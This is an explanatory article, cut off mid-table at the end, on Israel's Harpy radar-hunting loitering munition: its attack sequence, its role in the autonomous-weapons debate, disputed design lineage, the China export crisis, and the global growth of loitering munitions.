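# Harpy and the global spread of loitering munitions

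## How Harpy attacks radars and why it became a standard example of an autonomous weapon

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before it strikes. It circles where an enemy may have air-defence radars, and when one of them transmits, it dives on the source and destroys itself in the attack. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned manufacturer, began developing it in the 1980s. Many writers call Harpy the first loitering munition, although its ancestry is disputed. The class now includes smaller, camera-guided weapons such as the American Switchblade, the Russian Lancet and the Turkish Kargu-2. A wider term, one-way attack drone, covers any drone built to destroy itself on its target, including those that fly straight to fixed coordinates without waiting.

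IAI built Harpy for the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means destroying or silencing the radars and missiles that threaten aircraft. Many of these radars are mobile. A crew can transmit briefly, switch off and drive away, so an attacker may know roughly where a radar is but not precisely enough to aim at it. In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, IAI executive Boaz Levy described targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, and a weapon that waits in the air for them instead of relying on a precise reference point. Levy was promoting a smaller successor, but the same reasoning applies to the original Harpy. IAI still advertises that operators can launch Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location.

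### One flight

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reconstructs the attack sequence from IAI's publicity and the trade press. The crew sets a loitering area and the radio frequencies Harpy should search for. These frequencies are Harpy's target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a match for its intended kind of target. Harpy launches from a canister on a truck and flies itself to the area. It circles there while its anti-radiation seeker, a passive sensor that detects radar transmissions and steers the weapon towards their source, scans for the stored frequencies. When it finds a match, Harpy homes in on the signal and dives without anyone confirming the attack. If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, Harpy automatically breaks off, returns to circling and resumes the search.

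Harpy may also finish its flight without finding a radar. Watts and Bode report that the crew can program the Harpy NG, a later version from 2016, with a secondary target or a place to ditch.

Harpy's return to loitering makes it harder for a radar crew to wait out. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons, compares Harpy with the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which also homes on radars. HARM flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour over a range of some 90 kilometres, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to fire it at a particular radar for it to be useful. Harpy can stay in the air for two and a half hours, according to Scharre. A radar crew can therefore outlast a HARM by shutting down for five minutes, but it would have to keep its radar off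 for hours to outlast Harpy. Hostile aircraft can fly past during that time, which achieves most of the purpose of SEAD even if Harpy never hits anything.

Sources differ on how many hours Harpy can fly. Watts and Bode give a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours, both copied from IAI's then-current product page. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a sales page from the technology company Palladyne AI, also gives nine hours. Scharre gives two and a half hours and 500 kilometres. The distances probably measure different things, since 500 kilometres is how far an aircraft flies in two and a half hours at 200 kilometres an hour, while IAI's 200 kilometres is presumably the reach from the launcher. The gap in endurance may reflect upgrades, since the Harpy NG stays up longer than the original. All these figures are the manufacturer's own or closely based on them, and IAI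 now publishes less detail. Its current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), advertises "longer range and extended loitering capability" without figures and omits the weight of the warhead, which Watts and Bode describe only as high-explosive.

### What the crew decides and what the seeker measures

The people who launch Harpy decide where it will search, for how long, and for what class of object. They commit to attacking whatever hostile radars turn up, but, in Scharre's words, "the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it destroys." It chooses by matching a received signal to a stored one. Scharre is explicit that an autonomous weapon need not be clever. Its autonomy depends on how much freedom it has to search and strike, and greater intelligence alone would not change that.

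This simple mechanism works because radars are unusually easy to recognise. A radar has to transmit to work, and a receiver can measure the properties of the transmission and compare them with a list. Scharre writes that the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American project of the 1990s meant to search for and destroy tanks from the air, faced a harder problem because tanks do not emit. The United States cancelled it during development. Recognising a vehicle in a camera image requires quite different software, and the evidence for that software is much less clear.

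In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) distinguish objects that are military by nature, such as armoured fighting vehicles, from objects and people whose status depends on what they are doing. A target profile for the first kind is easier to defend legally, since civilians are unlikely to be using such objects. Air-defence radars are also military by nature, which partly explains why Harpy caused much less alarm than weapons aimed at people.

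The law of armed conflict requires more than recognising the radar. Before attacking, an attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. An anti-radiation seeker receives only a signal and its direction, which don't show who is standing beside the antenna or whether the radar's crew is trying to surrender. Someone therefore has to make the judgement at launch, for every place in the search area where a radar might come on, and it has to remain valid for as long as the weapon stays up. On IAI's figure, the judgement could be nine hours old when the warhead detonates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as quoted by Bode and Watts, calls this "more generalized decision-making in targeting", made with less knowledge of the eventual target and of the time and place of the strike. That loss of knowledge may matter little for a radar on an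 empty hillside, but it would matter in a town.

### Harop puts an operator back

IAI's next design, Harop, sometimes called Harpy 2, went on show in 2009 and dealt with this by changing the sensor. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, an IAI source said that an electro-optical seeker replaced the radiation seeker and a human operator entered the attack loop, "thereby greatly avoiding collateral damage". An electro-optical seeker is a day or infrared camera, usually with an operator watching the video. Like Harpy, Harop flies itself to a holding area. From there, according to the sequence Watts and Bode take from IAI, the operator directs it to the target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack, after which Harop tracks the target and dives. This arrangement, in which a person must approve each attack before it happens, is called having a human in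 the loop.

IAI advertises an ability to abort for both Harpy and Harop, but only Harop's protects bystanders. Harpy aborts when the radar signal disappears. The radar's crew can cause this by switching the radar off, but the people who launched the weapon play no part in it. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes an attack that human mission control supervises and can call off, for instance if a bus drives into view.

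The camera also lets Harop attack more kinds of target. Harpy cannot detect a radar that has switched off, but a Harop operator may still find it on video, along with objects that never transmit. IAI lists command posts, supply depots, tanks and unmanned surface vessels as targets. Harop is bigger than Harpy, with a three-metre wing and a 23-kilogram warhead according to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, though Israel Defense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* puts the warhead at 15 kilograms. Both articles give an endurance of six hours, but IAI now claims nine.

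Harop gives up Harpy's independence because it relies on a data link that an enemy can try to jam. The link carries video and the operator's commands, by satellite according to FlightGlobal. IAI's brochure promises immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, but navigation signals only give the aircraft its position and do not carry the video. Scharre sees the same tension in weapons design generally. Commanders want a link to their missiles, but the more they depend on links, the more an enemy gains by cutting them, and a missile that loses its link has only its onboard autonomy to fall back on.

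Some analysts cited by Watts and Bode nonetheless describe Harop as a weapon that homes on radars with no human intervention. This is hard to reconcile with IAI's account, in which Harop has a camera in place of the radiation seeker, and the analysts may be applying a description of Harpy to its successor. IAI's later Mini Harpy combines the two designs, with both a camera and a radiation seeker. IAI offers "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option", so whether a human makes the decision depends on the mode selected.

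### The debate on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2018

Harpy entered the public debate through a definition of autonomous weapons. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. That same month, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic released *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. The following spring Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that both publications, despite their very different purposes, endorsed a definition of robotic weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Heyns called these lethal autonomous robotics.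 The more common name is now autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human decision.

Harpy fits that definition about as well as any weapon could, yet Heyns's report presents it as something short of fully autonomous. The report states that robots with "full lethal autonomy have not yet been deployed", then lists Harpy among systems in use "with various degrees of autonomy and lethality", calling it a "'Fire-and-Forget' autonomous weapon system designed to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters". Heyns does not explain why. He may have been reserving full autonomy for machines that make decisions about people. Or he may have been applying his own distinction between automatic systems, which operate in structured and predictable surroundings, and autonomous ones, which can cope with open and changing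 surroundings, since matching a frequency is a rather automatic task. The label itself looks like a sales phrase. Heyns's footnote cites a website about Israeli weapons, and IAI's own advertising, in the version that Watts and Bode quote, uses the words "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon".

The report came before the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. According to the campaign group Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Harpy served as an example, but was sometimes described incorrectly. The news site Common Dreams (2013) wrote that it would "seek and destroy anything picked up by radar detection", when Harpy can attack only radars, not whatever a radar detects.

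Five years later, Scharre's *Army of None* removed the ambiguity by classifying weapons according to the human's role. In a semiautonomous weapon, a person chooses the specific target. In a supervised autonomous weapon, the machine chooses, but a person watches and can intervene. At least thirty countries had defensive systems of this kind, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In a fully autonomous weapon, the machine chooses and nobody can intervene. Scharre puts Harpy in this last group: "No human approves the specific target before engagement."

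Scharre classes a weapon as autonomous when the person launching it no longer needs to know of a particular target. HARM and Harpy both home on radar emissions, but they fall into different categories because HARM has minutes to search and Harpy has hours. One may object that a commander who sends Harpy against the radars in a valley has still chosen the targets as a group. Scharre answers that a human starts every weapon, so the distinction depends on how much freedom it has after launch. This is partly persuasive, but it makes the boundary a matter of degree. Scharre's dividing line is sensible, though a state that sells such weapons could draw it elsewhere.

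By Scharre's count, Harpy was also the only weapon of its kind still in use, which must be a large part of why it became the standard example. From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could fly a search pattern and attack a Soviet ship by itself. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on it, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". It could not reliably distinguish a warship from a merchant vessel, and if it found no target, the Navy had wasted an expensive missile. Harpy is less likely to hit a civilian object by mistake, because few of them transmit like an air-defence radar, but a Harpy that finds no target is also wasted.

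Reviewers then repeated the example but blurred its distinctions. Crichton (2018), in *In Army of None, a field guide to the coming world*, named HARM and Harpy together as systems with sophisticated autonomous features, although Scharre had compared them to show how they differ. The Arms Control Association's review, *Army of None*, described Harpy as striking radars "on its own volition", which implies much more than matching a radar's frequency.

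Bode and Watts write that Harpy is "often described" as an autonomous weapon system, but add in a note, citing the ICRC, that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. This caveat is a little puzzling for the basic Harpy, which has a radiation seeker and no camera, and so has no obvious other mode. It makes more sense for the versions IAI developed with a data link, and for the Mini Harpy, whose operator can choose the mode. The caveat may also reflect how little anyone has published about Harpy's use in combat. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for it without naming a battle or a radar, and the same words appear in the brochure for Harop.

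## Design histories, export records and look-alike aircraft

American and West German engineers were working on drones that wait for a radar and dive on it more than ten years before IAI had one to sell. Anyone who says later weapons descend from Harpy therefore has to show that they come from Harpy rather than from this earlier work.

### Radar-hunting drones of the 1970s

The American work began at the CIA with a model aircraft. Mr London 24/7, a member of the Secret Projects aviation forum, quotes a declassified agency history of the project, which was called AXILLARY. It says that the aerodynamicist Charles Adkins left an expensive spy-drone programme and, on a $5,000 contract, had a local model builder put an engine on a glider kit. The project's managers looked for a use for the aircraft only after it had been given an autopilot. In 1971 the CIA judged it too noisy and too visible on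 radar for covert reconnaissance. One of the agency's research offices suggested fitting a radar-homing unit and sending the aircraft against missile sites in North Vietnam. Being visible on radar was an advantage in this role, presumably because a radar crew would switch on their set to track the aircraft.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, took up the idea in early 1973, as the drone researcher Dan Gettinger recounts in *One way attack* (2023). DARPA wanted fleets of cheap drones that would circle until a radar began searching for aircraft and then dive into it. It left out the remote pilot to reduce cost and complexity. "We don't want a man in the loop," Brigadier General Lovic Hodnette told Congress in March 1975. The same feature later made Harpy controversial. The contractor built twelve drones, called E-45s, which first flew in June 1974 and were tested for their ability to home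 in on radars. Budget cuts and a drift towards more complicated designs kept them from entering service.

Gettinger writes that these programmes "likely contributed" to Harpy, but names no person, contract or document through which the knowledge reached Israel. IAI may not have needed such a link, because anyone in the industry could read about the American tests in the magazine Aviation Week. Extracts in a Secret Projects thread started by flateric show that the magazine was reporting on them by 1976.

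According to the same thread, the idea then spread to West Germany, whose air force began coordinating with the Americans in 1975. In May 1977 the manufacturer Dornier showed a small drone meant to attack radars at the Paris Air Show. It was tailless and two metres across, with a triangular "delta" wing and a propeller at the back. Harpy has the same layout, but the earliest date anyone gives for Harpy is nine years later. Dornier developed its aircraft into the Drohne Anti-Radar, or DAR. In 1983 Colonel Dieter Brunke of the West German air force said that Israel's use of drones in the October 1973 war had inspired the German programme.

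By the time Germany cancelled the DAR in 1994, IAI had finished Harpy and was reportedly selling it to China. These dates rule out a popular account, repeated in Bayou Renaissance Man's *The early days of drone warfare* (2026), that IAI developed Harpy from the DAR design after the project ended and its owners sold the design to Israel. An earlier transfer is possible but would need separate evidence. The same account says the Germans never produced a workable seeker head for the DAR. If so, a sale would have given IAI a fuselage and a wing, but IAI would still have had to develop the seeker, which was the harder problem.

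### The argument over South Africa's ARD-10

Kentron, a South African arms manufacturer, built a similar delta-winged weapon for attacking radars, the ARD-10, or Lark. Accounts differ on whether Harpy was derived from the Lark or the Lark was copied from Harpy.

In the first version, from UAS Vision's *The Shahed Story*, Kentron designed the ARD-10 in the 1980s, probably under the DAR's influence, and sold the design to IAI, which first tested Harpy in 1989. Bayou Renaissance Man, a blogger who mentions "some peripheral involvement" in the electronics of South African drones at the time, adds that the price was "a relative pittance". The blogger's closeness to the industry gives this recollection some weight, but the blogger does not claim to have witnessed the sale, and the dates are hard to reconcile. In the blog's account, the ARD-10 grew out of battles with Angolan air defences in 1987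 and 1988, and South Africa sold the design after the war ended and it had cancelled the project. IAI could hardly have turned a design bought that late into an aircraft ready for testing in 1989.

*Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* (Aviram, 2025), a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists South Africa among the countries whose industries imitated or copied Harpy. The evidence is a set of photographs of similar-looking aircraft, captioned "Imitations? Copies?"

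The unveiling dates of the two aircraft do not settle the matter. Gettinger's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) dates Harpy's unveiling to 1986 and the Lark's to 1991, which favours Aviram. But its source for the 1986 date is a US Army equipment guide printed thirty years later, and the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions In Focus* puts Harpy's unveiling in the early 1990s. Unveiling dates are also a poor guide to when design work began, especially in South Africa, which was under an arms embargo and had reason to keep its projects secret.

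The closest thing to a contemporary record is a clipping from Jane's International Defense Review of January 1993 about an arms show the year before. Graugrun, the forum member who posted it in *South African Drones/RPV's/UAV's*, writes that the ARD-10 had been selected but that the end of the war in Angola stopped the contracts. Graugrun also remembers the ARD-10 as the older aircraft and regrets that the Israelis went on to do well in a market South Africa had missed. Graugrun does not mention a sale to IAI, which someone who knew of one would surely have brought up there.

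The two industries did business with each other. South Africa bought its first five IAI Scout reconnaissance drones in 1980 and eventually owned more than a dozen, according to African Defence Review's *A history of South African UAVs*. Each side therefore had opportunities to learn from the other, but the sales do not show which one did. No contract, drawing or named engineer supports either story, so the question is best left open. Both companies could also have started from the aircraft Dornier exhibited in Paris.

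### Harpy in China

Harpy's sale to China is much better documented, because it caused a diplomatic crisis. Israel and China had made contact in 1979, thirteen years before they opened diplomatic relations, through the businessman Shoul Eisenberg. He lent Israeli officials a private Boeing 707 for secret trips to China. By 2000 the two countries had concluded more than sixty defence deals, worth one to two billion dollars on conservative estimates, according to Evron's *Between Beijing and Washington* (2013).

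China bought an undisclosed number of Harpys in 1994, according to US sources cited by the trade magazine Flight International. The price is usually given as about $55 million. Evron dates the sale to the late 1990s, perhaps because deliveries came some years after the contract. The United States does not seem to have objected publicly to the sale at the time.

American attitudes to Israeli arms sales to China had hardened by the time the drones needed work. In July 2000, under US pressure, Israel cancelled the sale to China of Phalcon, an airborne radar system that Washington feared would tilt the military balance in the Taiwan Strait. Israel later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation. IAI nonetheless signed a contract in 2003 to upgrade the Harpys, and China shipped them back to Israel in 2004. Late that year the United States demanded that Israel cancel the work and keep the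 aircraft. Harpy had no American-made subsystems, so Washington could not object that its own technology was being passed on, and relied instead on Israel's need for American support.

Israeli officials described the work as maintenance, but the Americans called it an upgrade and accused them of deception. The difference mattered because IAI was developing an improved Harpy with a data link and an electro-optical sensor alongside the radiation seeker. Flight International described a "squadron" of these drones circling together while a ground station or an aircraft assigned them targets. It is unclear how much of this China would have received, but the electro-optical sensor might have let Chinese crews attack radars that were not transmitting, as Harop can.

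In 2005 Israel sent the Harpys back without the upgrade. According to Evron, Washington also demanded that Israel suspend all defence technology relations with China, report in detail on past transfers, accept an American veto over defence and dual-use exports there, and remove the senior defence officials involved, including the ministry's director general. Israel broke off the defence relationship. The United States also suspended Israel's participation in its Joint Strike Fighter programme until that November. The dispute helped to change Israel's export law. In 2006 Israel took export licensing away from the defence ministry unit that also promoted arms sales, and a 2007 law gave the foreign ministry a formal part in licensing decisions.

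China had owned Harpy for years, so it already had access to the design. In 2017 a Chinese state exporter displayed a mock-up of the ASN-301, an anti-radiation drone, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition* (Dombe, 2017) cites Jane's description of the drone as a "near-copy" of Harpy. Gettinger's database dates the ASN-301's first appearance to 2011. Like Harpy, it has a delta wing and a rear propeller, weighs 135 kilograms and launches from a canister on a truck. It is slightly shorter and somewhat faster than Harpy. The exporter advertised a seeker that covers radar frequencies from 2 to 16 gigahertz, searches out to 25 kilometres and holds up to eight preset types of target. It also advertised a warhead that throws 7,000 fragments.

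The ASN-301 is the strongest case of descent from Harpy. Sales records show that China bought Harpy, so its engineers could have taken one apart, and the aircraft that followed has the same shape and does the same job. Evron also cites unconfirmed reports that Israel's deals with China included manufacturing know-how, though not that the Harpy sale did. It is unclear how much of the ASN-301's seeker is Israeli in origin. Aviram assumes that imitators generally copy the airframe and concept but use their own electronics. Only a comparison of its seeker with Harpy's could test this for the ASN-301.

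### Other reported buyers

The evidence of Harpy sales to other countries is thinner. The National Interest's *Why Loitering Munitions Are the Newest and Deadliest Threat* reports that Azerbaijan bought "Harpy NG or Harpy 2" in the 2010s and used it in fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. This is poor evidence of a Harpy sale, because Harpy 2 is another name for Harop. Azerbaijan very probably bought Harop, since IAI unveiled the NG only in 2016.

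India and South Korea also appear in lists of Harpy's customers, often without a date or a quantity. Shephard Media's *IAI and KAI to jointly develop loitering munitions* (2021) reports on an agreement between IAI and Korea Aerospace Industries. The agreement would make equal sense with or without an earlier South Korean purchase of Harpy. It also shows how IAI's expertise can spread without copying.

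Boaz Levy of IAI, the manufacturer, told Janes that two of the company's earlier loitering systems had "sold thousands of units in Israel and abroad". The figure evidently combines Harpy with Harop and exports with Israel's own purchases, so it doesn't show how many Harpys were sold abroad.

### Deltas in Taiwan, Turkey and Iran

Resemblance is the weakest of the common arguments that one design descends from another. A short, broad wing fits into a launch canister, and a propeller at the back leaves the nose free for a seeker, so engineers with the same task may well choose the same shape. Gettinger's database includes delta-winged attack drones from France, Russia, Pakistan and Ukraine. The French one, Sagem's Marula of 1991, weighs 135 kilograms, the same as Harpy. A similar outline is only a reason to look for other evidence of a connection.

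Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, unveiled in 2017, has Harpy's delta shape and was also designed to attack radars. Aviram includes it among the imitations. But Taiwan is unlikely to have bought Harpy itself. According to Evron, Israel stopped selling arms to Taiwan in the 1980s in return for a Chinese promise not to supply ballistic missiles to Arab states. Taiwanese engineers could have worked from photographs and published specifications, in which case they would have copied only Harpy's concept and shape.

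The case for Turkey's Kargı is even weaker. Lentatek showed this delta-winged drone in 2022, and Gettinger's database gives no dimensions for it, so there is little to compare beyond the silhouette. Kargı is easily confused with the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter that looks nothing like Harpy and comes from a different Turkish company, STM.

Iran's Shahed drones are the most important of the look-alikes because Russia has used so many of them against Ukraine. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), states that Iran's Shahed Aviation Industries copied Harpy and added satellite navigation to produce the Shahed-131, then enlarged it into the Shahed-136. CSIS takes this from a 2026 report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies and does not explain how Iran obtained a Harpy. Others trace the Shahed to the German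 DAR. Bayou Renaissance Man supposes that Iranian engineers studied the German, South African and Israeli aircraft.

The table compares Harpy with its alleged relatives. Harpy's length and weight come from Dombe, and its wingspan comes from UAS Vision. The Shahed measurements come from CSIS. The other measurements and all the dates come from Gettinger's database.

| Aircraft | First shown | Length | Wingspan | Weight | Guidance to target |
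|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dornier DAR | 1986 | 2.25 m | 2.0 m | 110 kg | Radar emissions |
| Harpy | 1986 (disputed) | 2.7 m | 2.1 m | 135 kg | Radar emissions |
| ARD-10 Lark | 1991 | 2.3 m | 2.1 m | 120 kg | Radar emissions |
| ASN-301 | 2011 | 2.5 m | 2.4 m | 135 kg | Radar emissions |
| Shahed-131 | 2014 | 2.6 m | 2.2 m | 135 kg | Satellite navigation |
| Shahed-136 | 2021 | 3.3–3.5 m | 2.5–3 m | 200 kg | Satellite navigation |

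The Shahed-131 nearly matches Harpy on these figures, but the database lists a shorter, wider and heavier Harpy (2.1 metres long, 2.4 metres across and 144 kilograms). When sources disagree by that much about one aircraft, a match to within ten or twenty centimetres between two aircraft cannot show that one design came from the other.

The engine is better evidence. According to CSIS, Iran reverse-engineered the Shahed-131's 38-horsepower rotary engine from the British AR731, which Harpy uses. The DAR had a two-cylinder piston engine. This favours Harpy as the model, though not conclusively, since Iran might have found the AR731 in another aircraft. The larger Shahed-136 has a copy of a German engine, the Limbach L-550, but this doesn't suggest that it descends from the DAR, whose engine came from another firm and had half as many cylinders. Parts recovered from a wreck can show which components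 a manufacturer bought or copied, but they are much weaker evidence of which airframe it copied, unless the copied parts are used in only one aircraft.

Even if CSIS is right about the airframe, Iran left out the part of Harpy that finds targets. A standard Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch and does not search, so it will miss a target that has moved. That makes it a one-way attack drone rather than a loitering munition, although Aviram uses the latter term. Its crew, unlike Harpy's, chooses the specific target. Aviram mentions an anti-radiation version of the later, jet-powered Shahed-238 but doubts that it is operational.

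Some drones designed for similar autonomy do not share Harpy's shape. The American E-45 had twin tail booms, yet its designers wanted it to find and attack radars without an operator. IAI's newer Harpy NG still targets radars, but Gettinger lists it as a canard, an aircraft with small control surfaces ahead of the main wing, rather than a delta. A count of delta-winged drones would therefore include many weapons that cannot select a target and miss some that can.

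### The American copy and the American licence

CSIS reports that US forces used a drone reverse-engineered from the Shahed-136, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The evidence for a lineage running from AXILLARY through Harpy and the Shahed back to the United States is much stronger for some links than for others. LUCAS is an acknowledged copy, the link from Harpy to the Shahed-131 is plausible, and the link from AXILLARY to Harpy rests on Gettinger's judgement that it is "likely". LUCAS has the Shahed's cheap long-range airframe but lacks the radar-hunting role for which AXILLARY was designed.

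IAI is now offering the Americans its radar-hunting capability as well. On 8 June 2026 it announced a partnership that gives Palladyne AI exclusive rights to produce and market Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States (Palladyne AI, 2026). Palladyne will make components and adapt the weapons to American requirements, while IAI supplies engineering support and "key subsystems". It is unclear from the announcement whether these include the radiation seeker. Such a licence can pass on knowledge that is hard to get from a photograph or a wreck, but it also lets IAI keep production of the most valuable parts in its own factories.

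Palladyne also plans to add its own software, SwarmOS, so that the drones can share sensor data with one another and with other vehicles. Its chief executive, Ben Wolff, distinguished the product from cheap drones, saying, "It's not a Shahed." He told Breaking Defense in *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026) that nobody else had perfected an anti-radiation capability on an aircraft of Harpy's size. China advertises the same capability for the ASN-301, though that doesn't prove its seeker works as well.

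American demand for Harpy is still uncertain. Palladyne's first target was a US Army competition for a munition that could reach more than 100 kilometres and attack air defences, with a prototype award of $100–200 million expected in October 2026. Wolff conceded that no Army requirement yet included homing on radar emissions, which the company intended to offer as an extra.

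## Surveys of manufacturers, models and sales

In 2017 Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel of Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone published a study of the loitering munitions then in use or development. They found about 35 types in eight countries. They defined a loitering munition as an uncrewed aircraft designed to attack ground targets beyond line of sight with an explosive warhead. Its distinguishing feature was the ability to stay in the air, "giving the targeter time to decide when and what to strike". The targeter used cameras to find the target and guide the aircraft to it.

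The study mentions Harpy as an early case, but Harpy fits this description poorly because it has no camera and no one uses its hours in the air to decide what to strike. By 2017 manufacturers were selling many loitering munitions to infantry as a more precise alternative to mortars, and Harpy, often credited as the first loitering munition, had become unusual among them.

### From 35 types to more than 200

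Gettinger counted again in 2023, this time for the Vertical Flight Society, an American technical society, and found more than 210 types from 32 countries. About 87 percent, or roughly 183, were in development or use, some five times the 2017 figure. The rest were historical designs going back to the early 1970s.

The two surveys counted different things, however. The second covered all one-way attack drones, a wider class than loitering munitions. Drone Wars, a British campaign group, points this out in *Small drones, big problem*, its review of the survey. The Vertical Flight Society (2023) nonetheless treated "one-way attack drones" as a synonym for loitering munitions when it announced the results. Usage is still unsettled. In May 2026 a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, classed the Shahed-136 as a loitering munition.

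The database that Gettinger published with the survey gives some idea of how much the wider definition matters. It lists 58 models unveiled by the end of 2017. Not counting Harpy, 13 of them date from 1991 or earlier, and several of those never entered service. Excluding those 13 leaves 45, compared with about 35 in the Bard study. The number of current types therefore grew about fourfold even with the wider definition applied throughout.

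Most of the growth came from new producers. More than half of the 32 countries seem to have entered the market after the Bard study. The United States and Israel accounted for nearly two-thirds of the systems that predate 2018, but for only 12 percent of the new models unveiled from 2018 to 2022. Asian producers unveiled more than a third of those new models. The American and Israeli share fell because companies elsewhere unveiled more than a hundred models in that period. By the database's dates, American and Israeli companies unveiled 16, up from 14 between 2013 and 2017.

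Harpy may have inspired some of the newcomers, but few copied its shape. Only 17 entries in the database have a delta wing, including Harpy and two earlier or contemporary German designs. Even if every later delta were a copy, the copies would make up less than a tenth of the models. The database does not record seekers, so it cannot show how many of the drones home in on radars.

A count of models also gives a prototype at an arms fair the same weight as a drone that a factory builds by the thousand. Some analysts use much shorter lists of producers. In 2025, Aviram named seven countries: Israel, Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Turkey and Taiwan. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, listed the same seven four years earlier. Both lists omit Poland, whose army ordered 10,000 Polish-made Warmates in May 2025. The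 manufacturer called this the largest single order for loitering munitions in the world.

### The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh

The growth was also sudden. Gettinger's database lists 14 new models for 2018, 17 for 2019 and nine for 2020, then about 45 for 2021 and 50 for 2022. The jump followed Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in the 44-day war of autumn 2020.

The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also treats that war as the turning point. Its compiler, Molly Campbell, writes that loitering munitions gained significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully, some thirty years after their introduction. The dataset records 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023, counting sales, leases and gifts. It covers military drones of every kind, many of them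 unarmed, so the total does not show how many loitering munitions were sold.

Campbell's "only" is a little too strong. According to the trade magazine European Security & Defence, US special forces acquired 1,000 Switchblade 300s between 2012 and 2020 and launched up to 400 of them in Afghanistan. Poland placed its first order for Warmates in 2017. The jump in new models also calls for some caution, because few companies can develop a weapon within months, so work on many of the 2021 models must have begun before the war. Organisers had also cancelled arms fairs in 2020 because of the pandemic, which probably delayed some unveilings. Still, the second large group of new models in 2022 suggests that the backlog was not the only cause.

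According to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, Azerbaijan entered the war with three types of Israeli loitering munition: IAI's Harop, Elbit's SkyStriker and Aeronautics' Orbiter. Small Wars Journal reports that it also made its own version of the Orbiter. Early in the fighting, Azerbaijan used loitering munitions to attack Armenia's S-300 long-range air-defence systems, which were among the most advanced Armenia had. President Ilham Aliyev claimed that Azerbaijan had destroyed seven launchers, two guidance stations and a radar, but CSIS says these numbers may be exaggerated. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* says Harop contributed to one strike on an S-300 site. Damage to the air defences then made it easier for Azerbaijan's other aircraft to attack tanks and artillery. The most prominent of these was the Turkish Bayraktar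 TB2, a reusable drone that drops small guided munitions and finds targets for other weapons.

IAI designed Harpy to attack air defences, and Harop is its direct successor. This is the best argument for seeing the war as a late influence of the Harpy family. Harpy itself was probably not used. European Security & Defence writes that Azerbaijan launched "numerous IAI Harpy", but CSIS lists only Harop among IAI's loitering munitions in the Azerbaijani arsenal, and the evidence that Azerbaijan ever bought Harpy is poor.

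The publicity also depended on video. Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted footage of the strikes on social media and showed some on billboards in Baku. RUSI gives this footage as one reason why the drones attracted more comment than any other Azerbaijani weapon. Much of the footage came from the TB2's cameras. Harpys might have destroyed some of the same radars, but they would not have sent back any video.

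Harop had drawn little attention on its own before 2020. It had been on show since 2009, and its first reported use in combat was in April 2016, in an earlier round of fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, according to the Topchubashov Center, a research group in Baku. Gettinger's database lists only eight new models for 2017. Unlike the 2016 fighting, the 2020 war ended in a clear victory for Azerbaijan, and Armenia's weaknesses contributed to it. Most of Armenia's air defences were obsolete Soviet systems that could not reach the TB2's altitude, and the S-300 was not designed to shoot down small drones.

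The war, in which Harpy's successor Harop played a prominent part, is therefore better treated as a separate cause. Without Harop, Azerbaijan would still have had two other Israeli loitering munitions and the TB2, but the S-300s might have survived longer.

### Switchblade, Lancet and Kargu-2

The best-known newer loitering munitions are much smaller than Harpy or Harop. The table's dates, weights and flight times for the three smaller weapons come from Gettinger's database.

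| Weapon | First shown | Weight | Time in the air | Typical user | Typical target | Sensor | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1986 (disputed) | 135 kg | 2.5–9 hours | Crew of a truck-mounted launcher | Air-defence radars | Anti-radiation seeker | Sets search area and frequencies before launch |
| Switchblade 300 | 2012 | 2.5 kg | 15 minutes | Infantry and special forces | People and light vehicles | Camera | Chooses target on video |
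| Lancet-3 | 2021 | 12 kg | 36 minutes | Front-line units | Artillery, vehicles and air defences | Camera | Usually chooses target on video |
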